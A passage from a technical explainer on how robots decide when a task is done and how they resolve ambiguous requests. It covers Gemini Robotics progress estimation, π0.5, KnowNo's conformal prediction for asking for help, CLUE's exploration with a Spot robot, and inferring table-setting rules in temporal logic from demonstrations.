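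ER 2 comes with two measures relevant to deciding when a robot should stop. The first is progress classification, in which the model uses a video to estimate how much of the task is complete, choosing from five equal bands that run from 0–20% to 80–100%. In Hansen and Xu's evaluation, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than competing models. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

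The model still picks the wrong band more than four times in ten. Some of these errors are probably harmless, since a task that is 59% complete looks almost the same as one that is 61% complete but belongs in a different band. Others may matter more, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

Even a perfect score would not be enough to determine when a robot should stop, because the top band includes unfinished tasks. In the earlier example of the table with two cups, four bowls and a bottle of ketchup, progress is 6/7, or 86%, with six of the seven items in the buckets, and 100% with all seven. Both values fall in the top band, so a robot that stopped on reaching that band would leave an item on the table.

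The bands are more useful for noticing problems during a task. If the estimate drops from 60–80% to 20–40%, the robot has probably undone something, and if it stays in one band for minutes, the robot may be stuck. Hansen and Xu suggest using the estimates this way, so that the robot can adjust its actions or retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. Because the estimates are only 57.4% accurate, a robot would do better to wait for several that agree than to react to one.

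### Finding the moment a step is done

The second measure, moment finding, is closer to what a robot needs to decide when to stop. The model has to identify the video frame in which an event occurs, such as a cup becoming full or a knot becoming tight. ER 2 was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. According to Hansen and Xu, it nearly matches much larger models and runs four times as fast.

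Whether a second matters depends on the step. A robot that notices a second late that it has put a plate in a rack loses only a second. But if a cup takes eight seconds to fill, an error of 0.96 seconds corresponds to 12% of the cup. The average also doesn't distinguish early errors from late ones. Stopping a pour late makes the coffee overflow, while stopping early only leaves the cup a little short. When the robot is setting down a plate, an early "done" is worse, because the gripper may open while the plate is still in the air.

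A live robot also has a harder job than a model watching a recording. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* gives an example in which the user uploads a finished video and asks when the task was completed. A finished video can show what happened afterwards, for instance that the knot held, but a robot deciding whether to let go of the string has only the frames up to now.

The same example lets the model answer that the task was never completed. For a robot, recognizing this may matter more than timing completion exactly, because stopping a second late is usually a small mistake compared with moving on from a failed step. An average timing error does not measure how often a robot makes that larger mistake.

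Google's two example prompts don't name the task or state the conditions for success. One is only a request for the time when "the task" was completed, and the other for how much of it was done by the last frame. The model therefore has to infer the goal from the robot's behavior, so a robot that carefully puts dishes in the sink looks successful even if its owner wanted them in the dishwasher. A developer can avoid this by including the conditions for success in the prompt, but someone still has to supply those conditions.

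*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that ER 2 can run tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It also describes a new test of whether ER 2 asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells developers not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

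Gemini Robotics 2.5, the newest model in the family, came out on 10 November 2026. It is a VLA, so it controls the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page lists robots it can control, from tabletop arms to complete humanoids. Judging by the 2025 system's failures, a better VLA should help with steps that the robot attempts but fumbles, which made up 9 of the 22 percentage points. It would do little about a wrong plan or a step that the orchestrator ends too early.

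### The next step and the movement from one model

The company Physical Intelligence uses a single model for both jobs. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a VLA that first writes the next sub-task as text and then produces the movement for it. Given the request "put away the dishes" and the current camera images, it might write "pick up the plate" and then move the arm accordingly. In symbols, with o for what the robot observes, ℓ for the request, ℓ̂ for the sub-task and a for the next stretch of movement,

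π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The first factor is the probability of the movement given the sub-task, and the second is the probability of choosing that sub-task given the request. The model therefore chooses the movement without using the original request. If it writes "pick up the cup" when the person wanted only the plates moved, the robot will reach for the cup.

The model needed separate training data to split requests well. Annotators labelled the sub-tasks in robot recordings by hand. Expert users also guided a trained robot through household tasks using only words, choosing a suitable sub-task command at each point. Black and colleagues treat these sessions as demonstrations in language, because the person shows the model which step to pick and the robot can already make the movements.

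In tests in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in its training data, π0.5 worked out the steps for requests such as "place the dishes in the sink" itself and succeeded consistently. Each task took about two to five minutes, and its score was the share of steps completed.

This design has no separate success detector. The model keeps predicting the next sub-task from the latest images, so if a bowl slips out of the gripper, the next prediction can be to pick it up again. The VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 showed the same behavior on a smaller scale. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the VLA's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

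It is an elegant solution as long as the current images show what has already happened. If they don't, as with the hand next to a closed door that the robot may or may not have walked through, the model has no record of earlier steps, whereas an orchestrator that follows a written plan at least has that plan to refer to.

The Gemini Robotics Team compared the two approaches on their eight long tasks. Their VLA on its own averaged at most 44% progress, while the version with ER 1.5 as orchestrator often came close to 80%. This favours the two-part design but isn't decisive, because the VLA is a smaller model built mainly for movement and, unlike π0.5, wasn't specially trained to choose sub-tasks. Long household tasks also remain hard for systems built on π0.5. *Openpi Comet* (Team Comet, 2025) describes one such system, which came a close second in a competition on simulated household activities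 with a validation score of 0.345 out of 1.

### Confusing the steps with the goal

When a robot fails at a long task, it is often unclear whether it misunderstood the goal, chose bad steps or dropped something. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separately tests abilities such as understanding a goal and choosing steps. It gives language models a written description of a simulated home, so errors in vision or movement cannot cause a failure. Two of its four tests concern splitting a request into steps.

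In goal interpretation, the model turns a request into a list of conditions that should hold at the end. The benchmark compares this list with one written by annotators. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that are on the annotators' list, and recall is the share of the annotators' conditions that are on the model's list. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In sub-goal decomposition, the model receives the correct final conditions and must list intermediate ones. A search program then looks for actions that connect them, and the model succeeds if the result reaches the goal.

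Li and colleagues tested 18 models in two simulators. BEHAVIOR has long tasks with detailed goals, and VirtualHome has shorter ones, some with names as vague as "drink" or "work".

| Model | Goal F1, BEHAVIOR | Goal F1, VirtualHome | Sub-goals succeed, BEHAVIOR | Sub-goals succeed, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7% | 33.0% | 39.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 36.5% | 49.0% | 87.6% |
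| o1-preview | 81.6% | 42.7% | 60.0% | 89.4% |

In the BEHAVIOR simulator, the models mostly interpreted the goal correctly but then failed to split it into sub-goals. In the VirtualHome simulator, they were poor at working out the goal but split it up well when given the correct one.

The most telling error in VirtualHome was mistaking a step for part of the goal. For the task "drink", GPT-4o listed an open freezer among the final conditions. A robot may well need to open the freezer to get a cold drink, but if it checked its work against this list, it would count the task as unfinished once it shut the freezer door. Such errors make the list longer. With 32% precision and 65% recall, o1-preview listed about twice as many conditions as the annotators.

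Models also took everyday phrases too literally. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table, whereas the annotators had it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and expect the listener to use a plate.

When language models split goals into steps in BEHAVIOR, their most common error was leaving out a step, such as opening a closed container before taking something out of it. o1-preview made this error in 25% of attempts, GPT-4o in 37% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 44%. Steps were in the wrong order in only 5% to 11% of attempts, and 1% to 3% included invented objects or actions. In VirtualHome, the typical error was an unnecessary step, such as opening a box that was already open, which occurred in 12% to 25% of attempts.

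Newer results on the benchmark are mixed. *ReCAPA* (2026) presents a method for correcting plans before errors build up and reports a goal F1 of 84.8% in BEHAVIOR, slightly above the best score from 2024. The method's success rate for sub-goals rose to 94.5% in VirtualHome but was only 53% in BEHAVIOR, below what Li and colleagues measured for o1-preview. Small models have improved considerably. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), the open model openPangu-7B went from 41% to 73% on sub-goals in VirtualHome. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than any of these, so the kinds of error are more informative than the exact rates.

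Sometimes a model can generate the right goal but doesn't give it as its default answer. In *Generate-then-Rank*, Lei and Liang (2026) had a small model generate nine answers per request, then trained it to rank whole answers against each other. For "wash dishes with dishwasher", the annotators listed five conditions: the dishwasher is closed, it is switched on, and the plate, the cup and the dish soap are each "on" it. The model's default answer left out the soap, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. Ranking selected another of its answers, which included all five conditions.

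Taken literally, even the complete list has the plate and the cup on top of a closed dishwasher, so a model that put them inside would presumably lose points.

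## Settling what was meant by asking or by looking: KnowNo and CLUE

A planner such as SayCan follows whichever reading of a request its language model rates most likely. When two readings are almost equally likely, the choice is little better than chance, and the person never learns that the robot guessed. The robot could instead ask the person, or go and look. KnowNo, developed by researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind in 2023, provides a rule for when to ask, with a statistical guarantee. In CLUE, from September 2026, another group sent a four-legged robot to look for things without telling it what would count as finding them.

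### Which bowl goes in the microwave

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) described a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" that sees two bowls, one plastic and one metal. In the paper's method, KnowNo, a language model first wrote four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The program labelled these A to D and added E, "an option not listed here". It gave the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Scoring letters rather than whole sentences avoids the problem that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

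A robot can't rely on these probabilities as they are, because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo therefore used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from calibration examples, in this case scenarios where someone had already marked the right option. If exactly one option reached the threshold, the robot carried it out. If several did, it showed them to the person, who picked one or stopped the robot if the right option was missing.

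### Setting the threshold with 19 examples

For each calibration example, the method computes an error score,

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option).

A small s means that the model favoured the right option. With n examples and an allowed error rate ε, the method sorts the error scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that error score is q, an option passes when its probability is at least 1 − q.

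With 19 examples and an error allowance of 20%, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so q is the 16th smallest error score. If q is 0.70, the threshold is 0.30. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.46 and the metal bowl 0.34. Both pass, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probabilities might be 0.88 and 0.05. Only the plastic bowl would pass, so the robot would go ahead.

This works for any task, as long as all the scenarios come independently from the same source. The new scenario and the 19 old ones give 20 error scores, and the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when they are ranked. The right option passes whenever the new score is among the 16 smallest, so its chance of passing is 16/20, or 80% (ties can raise this a little). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty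 Quantification*, show that, in general, the right option is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε and, leaving ties aside, at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1). With n = 19 examples, that is between 80% and 85%.

This argument doesn't require a good model. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities during calibration, so the threshold drops, more options pass, and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they tried GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E. The robot still met the target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

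The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios, so the rate could be noticeably lower with an unlucky set of 19. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and lowered the allowed error rate slightly, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the set they had. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

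### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same source as the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in one family's kitchen has no guarantee in another, where people may own different bowls and mean different things by "the bowl". The person also has to answer correctly, the text given to the model has to describe the scene completely, and the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen step.

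Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers requests on average, not each kind of request. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to do worse than promised on hard groups of cases and better on easy ones. If one request in ten involves a metal bowl, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still be right on 80% of all requests. The method also counts all errors equally, whether the robot starts a fire in a microwave or puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

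In a task with several steps, each step changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues extended KnowNo to these tasks by treating the whole sequence as one example and scoring it by the step where the right option had the lowest probability. A threshold that keeps the right option at that step also keeps it at every other step, so the error allowance applies to the whole task.

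### How often the robot had to ask

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the text given to the model. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as the one about the bowl. The target was for 75% of plans to be correct in the first experiment and 85% in the second. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule, which adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the highest, until they reach a set total.

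| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of attempts |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of attempts |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of attempts |
| Office kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of attempts |
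| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans were correct at almost exactly the target rate, as the theory predicts. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee does not cover errors in execution. Asking roughly doubled the success rate for sorting food, but the robot needed help in 92% of attempts, so it saved people little effort. It needed help so often partly because the experiment was designed to withhold preferences, which the robot often had no other way to learn.

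### Asking always or never

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) later tested KnowNo and two related methods on 800 examples from a new collection of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. In each pair, one version is clear and the other leaves out a detail, such as saying to pour coffee into "a mug" instead of "a ceramic mug" when there are several mugs. When the missing detail is a matter of preference, as it is here, a good method should ask only about the unclear version. With the four language models tested, the newest being GPT-4 and Llama 3, the methods tended to ask either always or never. Simply telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" produced more accurate sets of options in most cases.

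This doesn't contradict the original results. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its own kitchen data with GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79% of cases and asked for help in 80%, in line with the earlier findings. Those tasks were short and had only three or four objects in view. A robot that always asks satisfies any such guarantee, so meeting the guarantee is little evidence that the questions are sensible.

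Ivanova and colleagues also distinguish questions worth asking from questions that would annoy people. A robot should always ask about preferences, such as which mug someone wants, and rarely about common sense, such as whether to toast bread in the toaster. It should also hold back on safety questions, though an unnecessary question is more forgivable there. By this standard, a robot shouldn't have to ask about the bowls, because somebody who says "place the bowl in the microwave" expects the listener to know that metal doesn't go in.

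### When a question is worth the interruption

KnowNo doesn't account for whether it has just asked a question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, present a system that penalizes interrupting the person. The system, BALI, cooks with a person who starts with a vague wish like "I want a quick Italian dinner". The robot and the person take turns. After each of the person's actions, a language model updates a list of dishes the person might be making and how likely each one is. Fetching oats and fruit, for instance, suggests fruit oatmeal or a parfait.

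BALI measures its uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

summed over the possible dishes g. With n dishes on the list, it asks a question when

H > C(t) × log n.

H is at most log n, so H / log n runs from 0, when the robot is sure of one dish, to 1, when all are equally likely. C(t), the penalty for interrupting, is high right after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. For four dishes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H / log n is 0.68. If the penalty starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.04 per step, the robot stays quiet for five steps and asks at the sixth, when the penalty has fallen to 0.66.

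To choose a question, BALI estimates how much entropy would remain after each possible answer and picks the question that leaves the least on average. "Do you want something warm or chilled?" would separate oatmeal from a parfait, but a question about fruit would not, because both contain it. But BALI decides whether to ask based on how uncertain the robot is, not on how much the best question would help, so the robot may interrupt even when none of its questions would tell the dishes apart.

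In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions. Asking questions cut its mistakes from 4.90 per session to 3.12 or 4.10, depending on the language model, and raised the share of the time it ranked the right dish first from 57.5% to 79% or 75%. Much of BALI's advantage came from combining the person's words with their actions, since the alternatives, most of which used only one of the two, all made more than 11 mistakes. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made errors, and only three sessions used a real robot. In one of these, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, was told the bowl, and correctly concluded that the dish was salad, though the person objected when it poured oil into the bowl.

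*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) also assigns penalties to mistakes. The robot can act, ask or refuse. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. If the robot is 80% sure that an instruction is clear and otherwise thinks it ambiguous, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for acting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for asking, so it asks. It acts if it is more than 5/6, or about 83%, sure. If the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, it has to be about 95% sure that the instruction is clear before it acts.

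Derner fitted this method on household instructions and compared it with a rule modelled on KnowNo, using three small language models from late 2026. On new household instructions, the KnowNo-style rule had a higher penalty, at 0.40 per instruction against 0.28. For a factory cell and a delivery robot, where neither method had any calibration examples, the penalties were 0.053 and 0.052, so the older rule did about as well as Derner's method even though its guarantee no longer applied. Neither method approved any of the 142 unsafe instructions. The comparison tested only decisions about written instructions and did not involve running a robot.

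### Looking for the hazardous barrel

Asking only works if somebody knows the answer. A person who tells a robot to "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" presumably doesn't know which barrel it is. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to introduce CLUE, which finds the answer by exploring. The robot starts in an unfamiliar place with no map and no information about where the barrels are, whether anything covers them, or what marks one as hazardous.

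In a standard search problem, the robot knows what it is looking for and only the location is hidden. Here, what counts as success is hidden too. Ravichandran and colleagues describe each task by a set G of acceptable end states, which the robot never sees and has to infer from the request and from what it finds. The robot finishes by declaring the task done, and its reward is

- +1 if it declares the task done in a state that belongs to G,
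- −1 if it declares the task done in any other state,
- 0 for every other action.

Running out of actions also gives a reward of 0, so never answering is better than answering wrongly. If the robot believes with probability p that it is in an acceptable state, declaring has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Discounting the reward for every action keeps the robot from searching forever. Suppose there are two barrels, one of them hazardous, and the robot is 70% sure which. Answering at once has an expected reward of 0.4. If driving over and reading the label takes two actions and shows for certain which barrel is hazardous, and each action discounts the reward by 5%, looking first has an expected reward of 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

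The formula checks the state of the world, not the content of the robot's answer. That works for fetching a cart, but someone who asks a robot to find something mainly wants a correct answer. Taken literally, the formula would give +1 to a robot that stood next to the right barrel but named the wrong one.

### A written list in place of probabilities

Calculating the best action exactly would require a probability for every possible combination of how the surroundings are arranged and what the request means. CLUE replaces these probabilities with a short written list, which a language model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) rewrites before every action. The list contains the goal, what the robot has confirmed, what it is guessing, what it has ruled out, and what is still uncertain. Because the list has no probabilities, the choice between answering and looking further depends on the language model's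 judgment. CLUE uses a reward to define what the robot should achieve, but doesn't train the model on it.

The robot also builds a three-dimensional map as it walks. Each small cube of space in the map stores a numerical description of what the camera saw there. When the language model starts a search for barrels, CLUE compares these descriptions with the word "barrel" and with background words such as "ground" and "wall". It groups cubes that match "barrel" clearly better than the background words into possible barrels, works out where the robot should stand to view each one, and suggests a short route past them. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can search for "backpack" and then "bag".

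For the barrel, the map produced three candidates. The table reconstructs roughly how the list changed after that.

| What the robot did | Confirmed | Guessed | Ruled out | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the map | Nothing yet | Three barrels | Nothing yet | Which are barrels, and what marks a hazard |
| Inspected the first candidate | Nothing yet | Two barrels | First candidate, not a barrel | What the others are |
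| Inspected the other two | Two barrels under tarps | One holds something hazardous | First candidate | What is under the tarps |
| Removed a tarp and read the sign | Second barrel holds water | Third barrel is hazardous | First candidate, second barrel | What the third holds |
| Removed the other tarp and read the sign | Third barrel holds dangerous chemicals | | First candidate, second barrel | |

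Nobody told the robot to remove a tarp or read a sign. These sub-goals appeared only after it found the tarps, so no planner could have listed them at the start. The "ruled out" column keeps the robot from returning to the first candidate, and the "uncertain" column shows what to check next. To check it, the robot can ask a vision-language model a specific question about the camera image, such as whether the barrel contains anything hazardous.

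### Fifteen tasks with a Spot robot

Ravichandran and colleagues ran CLUE on Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in two indoor areas and outside an office park. They compared it with an oracle, which received step-by-step instructions for each task, and with NLMaps, an earlier planner. NLMaps had the same map and actions as CLUE but used the first result of its map search and never revised its plan. CLUE completed 13 of the 15 tasks, the oracle 14 and NLMaps 3.

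| Type of task | Number of tasks | CLUE succeeded | NLMaps succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar objects apart | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Finding something that serves a purpose | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Uncovering hidden objects | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each method attempted each task only once, so the one-task gap between CLUE's 13 successes and the oracle's 14 could easily be luck. The gap between CLUE and NLMaps, which succeeded 3 times, is too large to put down to luck so easily. But it doesn't show which part of CLUE matters most, because NLMaps could neither check what it had found nor change its plan. It usually walked to the first candidate and stopped there, even if the map had mistaken something else for the object. CLUE's extra checking made it slower, averaging 223 seconds per task compared with 175 for the oracle.

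Mapping the scene in more detail did not remove the need to look again. The researchers gave the recordings from CLUE's runs on the nine laboratory tasks to DAAAM, a system that describes every object and area it sees before it knows the task. DAAAM had to answer from those descriptions and succeeded on two tasks, while CLUE had succeeded on seven. The descriptions were often too general to tell similar objects apart, and they could not include what was under a tarp. DAAAM also used about twelve times as much text from the vision-language model as CLUE did.

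One of CLUE's two failures came from a grasp that went wrong. In the other, CLUE was asked for "something to carry my robot outside" and suggested a packing box when it should have suggested a cart. (The results show no failure among the tasks about finding something for a purpose, where this request seems to belong.) More inspection would hardly have helped, because the robot had identified the box correctly but misjudged which end states the person would accept. The person could have corrected this in a few words, but CLUE cannot ask the person anything before it answers. Its six types of action are driving, inspecting, grasping, placing, searching the map and giving a final answer.

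### What a person knows and what the room shows

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested asking and looking on the same nine tabletop scenes. One version of the robot arm could move its camera and ask questions. Two could only ask, from a fixed view, and a fourth simply chose an object. Each version tried each scene once, for 36 trials in all.

In five scenes, the right object was in view but the detail that identified it was covered or too small to read. The robot that moved its camera got all five right without asking. The two versions that could only ask also got all five right, with one question each, because the person could see what the camera couldn't. Looking sometimes took more work than asking. The robot needed 16 new views to find out which of two books with the same title was the first volume, when a single question would have been enough.

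In two other scenes, the requested box of medicine was outside the camera's view, and the versions that couldn't move the camera failed both times. One of them asked whether the person wanted the white object on the left or the black one, when the right answer was neither. A robot can only offer choices it knows about. KnowNo's option E lets the person say that the right answer is missing, but KnowNo's guarantee still depends on a complete description of the scene.

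In the last two scenes, three boxes of medicine were in plain sight, and the person hadn't said which one they wanted. The robot couldn't find that out just by looking, but a closer look let it ask a better question. It could list the medicines by name, and the person could reply that they wanted one for stomach problems. A version with a fixed view asked, "Do you mean the object on the right with a colorful pattern?" When the person answered with the name of the medicine, it asked the same question again.

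Sometimes a person's earlier actions show what they meant. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a text-based test built around requests such as "can you hand me that one on the table please?" Someone who has just put fruit on the countertop to slice it probably wants the knife. Asking "which one?" would be safe, but the robot shouldn't need to, and looking harder at the table wouldn't help. The learning agents that Wan and colleagues tried succeeded in fewer than 20% of new cases, but BALI's results suggest that language models have made this kind of inference much easier.

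None of these systems handles disagreement between the two sources well. A label may contradict what the person says, and either could be right, for instance if somebody has refilled the barrel marked "water". KnowNo's guarantee assumes the person's answer is correct, and CLUE assumes the camera can see whatever matters once the robot is in the right place. Liu and Yang leave such conflicts out of their experiments, and suggest that the robot would have to judge which source is more reliable before deciding whether to look again, ask again or put off the choice.

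## Learning the rules of a laid table from demonstrations

People can also show a robot what they mean by doing the task themselves. This works well for rules that people don't think to mention, such as putting the plate down before the bowl that goes on it. Ankit Shah and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a program that infers such rules from recordings of people laying a table. A few recordings usually fit many sets of rules, so the program gives each set a probability, and the robot takes several sets into account when it plans.

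### Three rules for a table

The goal definitions in BEHAVIOR-1K describe only the desired final state. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, can also describe what must happen before it. Its formulas combine propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, with operators for time. F means "eventually", G means "always" (from "globally"), U means "until", and ¬ means "not".

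| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F fork | The fork is in its place at some point |
| ¬bowl U plate | The bowl stays off the table until the plate is in place |
| G ¬knife-on-left | The knife is never on the left |

A program can check these formulas against a recording, given a list of the propositions that were true at each step. If someone puts down the fork, then the bowl, then the plate, the recording satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The "until" in the second formula also requires that the plate eventually be put down.

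### A probability for every set of rules

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues used 71 demonstrations of people laying a table with up to eight pieces: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The demonstrators also had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the wrists.

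A candidate formula is a complete set of rules joined by "and". The program allowed three kinds of rule: something must always hold, a piece must eventually be in place, or one piece must come before another. Even so, one of the researchers' schemes for generating orders allows about 200 million candidates for this table. The program therefore drew 10,000 samples instead of checking every candidate. It scored them with Bayes' theorem,

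P(formula | demonstrations) ∝ P(formula) × P(demonstrations | formula).

The first factor on the right, the prior, is the formula's probability before the program has processed any demonstrations. The second favors strict formulas by multiplying a formula's weight by 2ᴺ for each demonstration that satisfies all N of its rules. If each rule were a coin flip, a demonstration would satisfy all N only once in 2ᴺ times, so a long list of satisfied rules is unlikely to be due to chance.

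Suppose candidate A contains the right rules, and candidate B adds that the fork must come before the spoon and starts out one tenth as probable as A. In three demonstrations, the fork happens to come first, and each one doubles B's probability relative to A's. The ratio of B to A is then 8 to 10, so B has a probability of 44% if these are the only candidates. After ten such demonstrations, B would be about 100 times as probable as A, even if the demonstrator placed the fork first only out of habit.

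A demonstration with the spoon first would count heavily against B. The researchers set the penalty so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it, which leaves room for the occasional mistake.

The true rules were to avoid the centrepiece, place every piece that the meal required, and put down the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. Shah and colleagues measured the similarity between an inferred formula and these rules by dividing the number of rules in both by the number in either, and it exceeded 90%. But with a prior that favoured long sequences, the formula inferred from all 71 demonstrations still included a rule that nobody had intended, that the fork comes before the spoon, which held in all but four of them. A robot that obeyed this rule would still lay the table correctly, but it would have to hold back the spoon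 whenever the fork was missing.

### Four ways to satisfy several formulas

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compares having a robot adopt the most probable formula with three alternatives. In each case, a formula counts as +1 if the execution satisfies it and −1 if not.

- "Most likely" considers only the most probable formula.
- "Maximum coverage" adds up the +1s and −1s for all formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
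- "Minimum regret" multiplies each +1 or −1 by the formula's probability before adding them up.
- "Chance constrained" does the same, but only for the most probable formulas, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable risk.

To see how they can disagree, imagine a household with both left-handed and right-handed people. The robot has three candidates, with invented probabilities:

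- A (0.40): the knife is never on the left.
- B (0.35): the knife ends up on the left.
- C (0.25): the knife ends up on the left and the fork on the right.

The usual layout, with the knife on the right, satisfies only A. The mirrored layout satisfies B and C.

| Criterion | Usual layout | Mirrored layout | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | +1 | −1 | Usual |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Mirrored |
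| Minimum regret | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 | Mirrored |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05 | 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 | Usual |

Minimum regret picks the layout most likely to be acceptable. A layout with probability p of being acceptable scores 2p − 1, the same expression as CLUE's expected reward for declaring a task done. The chance-constrained robot drops C because A and B already add up to 0.75, so it leaves out support that would have changed its choice.

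Maximum coverage and minimum regret give the same layout here, but partly because of the particular probabilities. If they were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, minimum regret would favor the usual layout, while maximum coverage would still favor the mirrored one because it counts B and C separately, even though they are nearly the same rule. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts, where each formula counts as one person's vote, and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations.

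Formulas inferred from one set of demonstrations usually conflict less than these do, since the same demonstrations satisfy most of them. Often one formula is a stricter version of another, so a robot that obeys the stricter one satisfies both.

### Remembering which piece came first

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward that depends on the current state, and the current state may not show whether the robot placed the plate before the bowl. PUnS solves this by adding an automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Each automaton state records what each formula still requires, or that the robot has already violated it.

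In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), Shah, Wadhwania and Shah illustrate this with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Formula 1, with probability 0.3, requires the bowl to be on the table, the fork to stay off it, and the plate to be placed before the bowl. Formula 2, with probability 0.7, has the same requirements for the bowl and fork but none for the plate. The automaton for this example has five states.

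| What has happened | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Reward under minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Open | Open | 0 |
| Plate placed | Open, needs the bowl | Open, needs the bowl | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | Met | Met | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Bowl without the plate | Broken | Met | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork placed | Broken | Broken | −1.0 |

"Met" here means that only the ban on placing a fork remains. Execution ends at that point, so the robot gets its reward without having to prove that it will never place one.

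The learning algorithm treats the state of the table and the state of the automaton as one combined state, so the reward again depends only on the current state. This turns the uncertain goal into an ordinary reward that any standard reinforcement-learning method can use. The reward is sparse, but the robot only chooses which piece to place next, so it is much more likely to succeed by chance than an arm that moves at random.

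The automaton also lets the robot learn more from each attempt. The rules the robot has already broken don't affect whether the gripper manages to place the spoon, so after each action the program can update its estimates for every state of the automaton, as if the robot had reached the same table by different routes. In the experiments, this made learning faster and more consistent.

### Twenty real tables and 20,000 simulated ones

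For the main test, Shah and colleagues chose the probabilities inferred from 30 demonstrations because these left the most uncertainty. They covered 25 candidate formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. The robot trained in a simulation where each attempt to place a piece had an 80% chance of success. The researchers then ran the policy on a UR-10 robot arm with ready-made movements for picking up and placing each piece.

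They tested every criterion except maximum coverage, with 20 real executions and 20,000 simulated ones for each setting.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Real errors | Simulated errors | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
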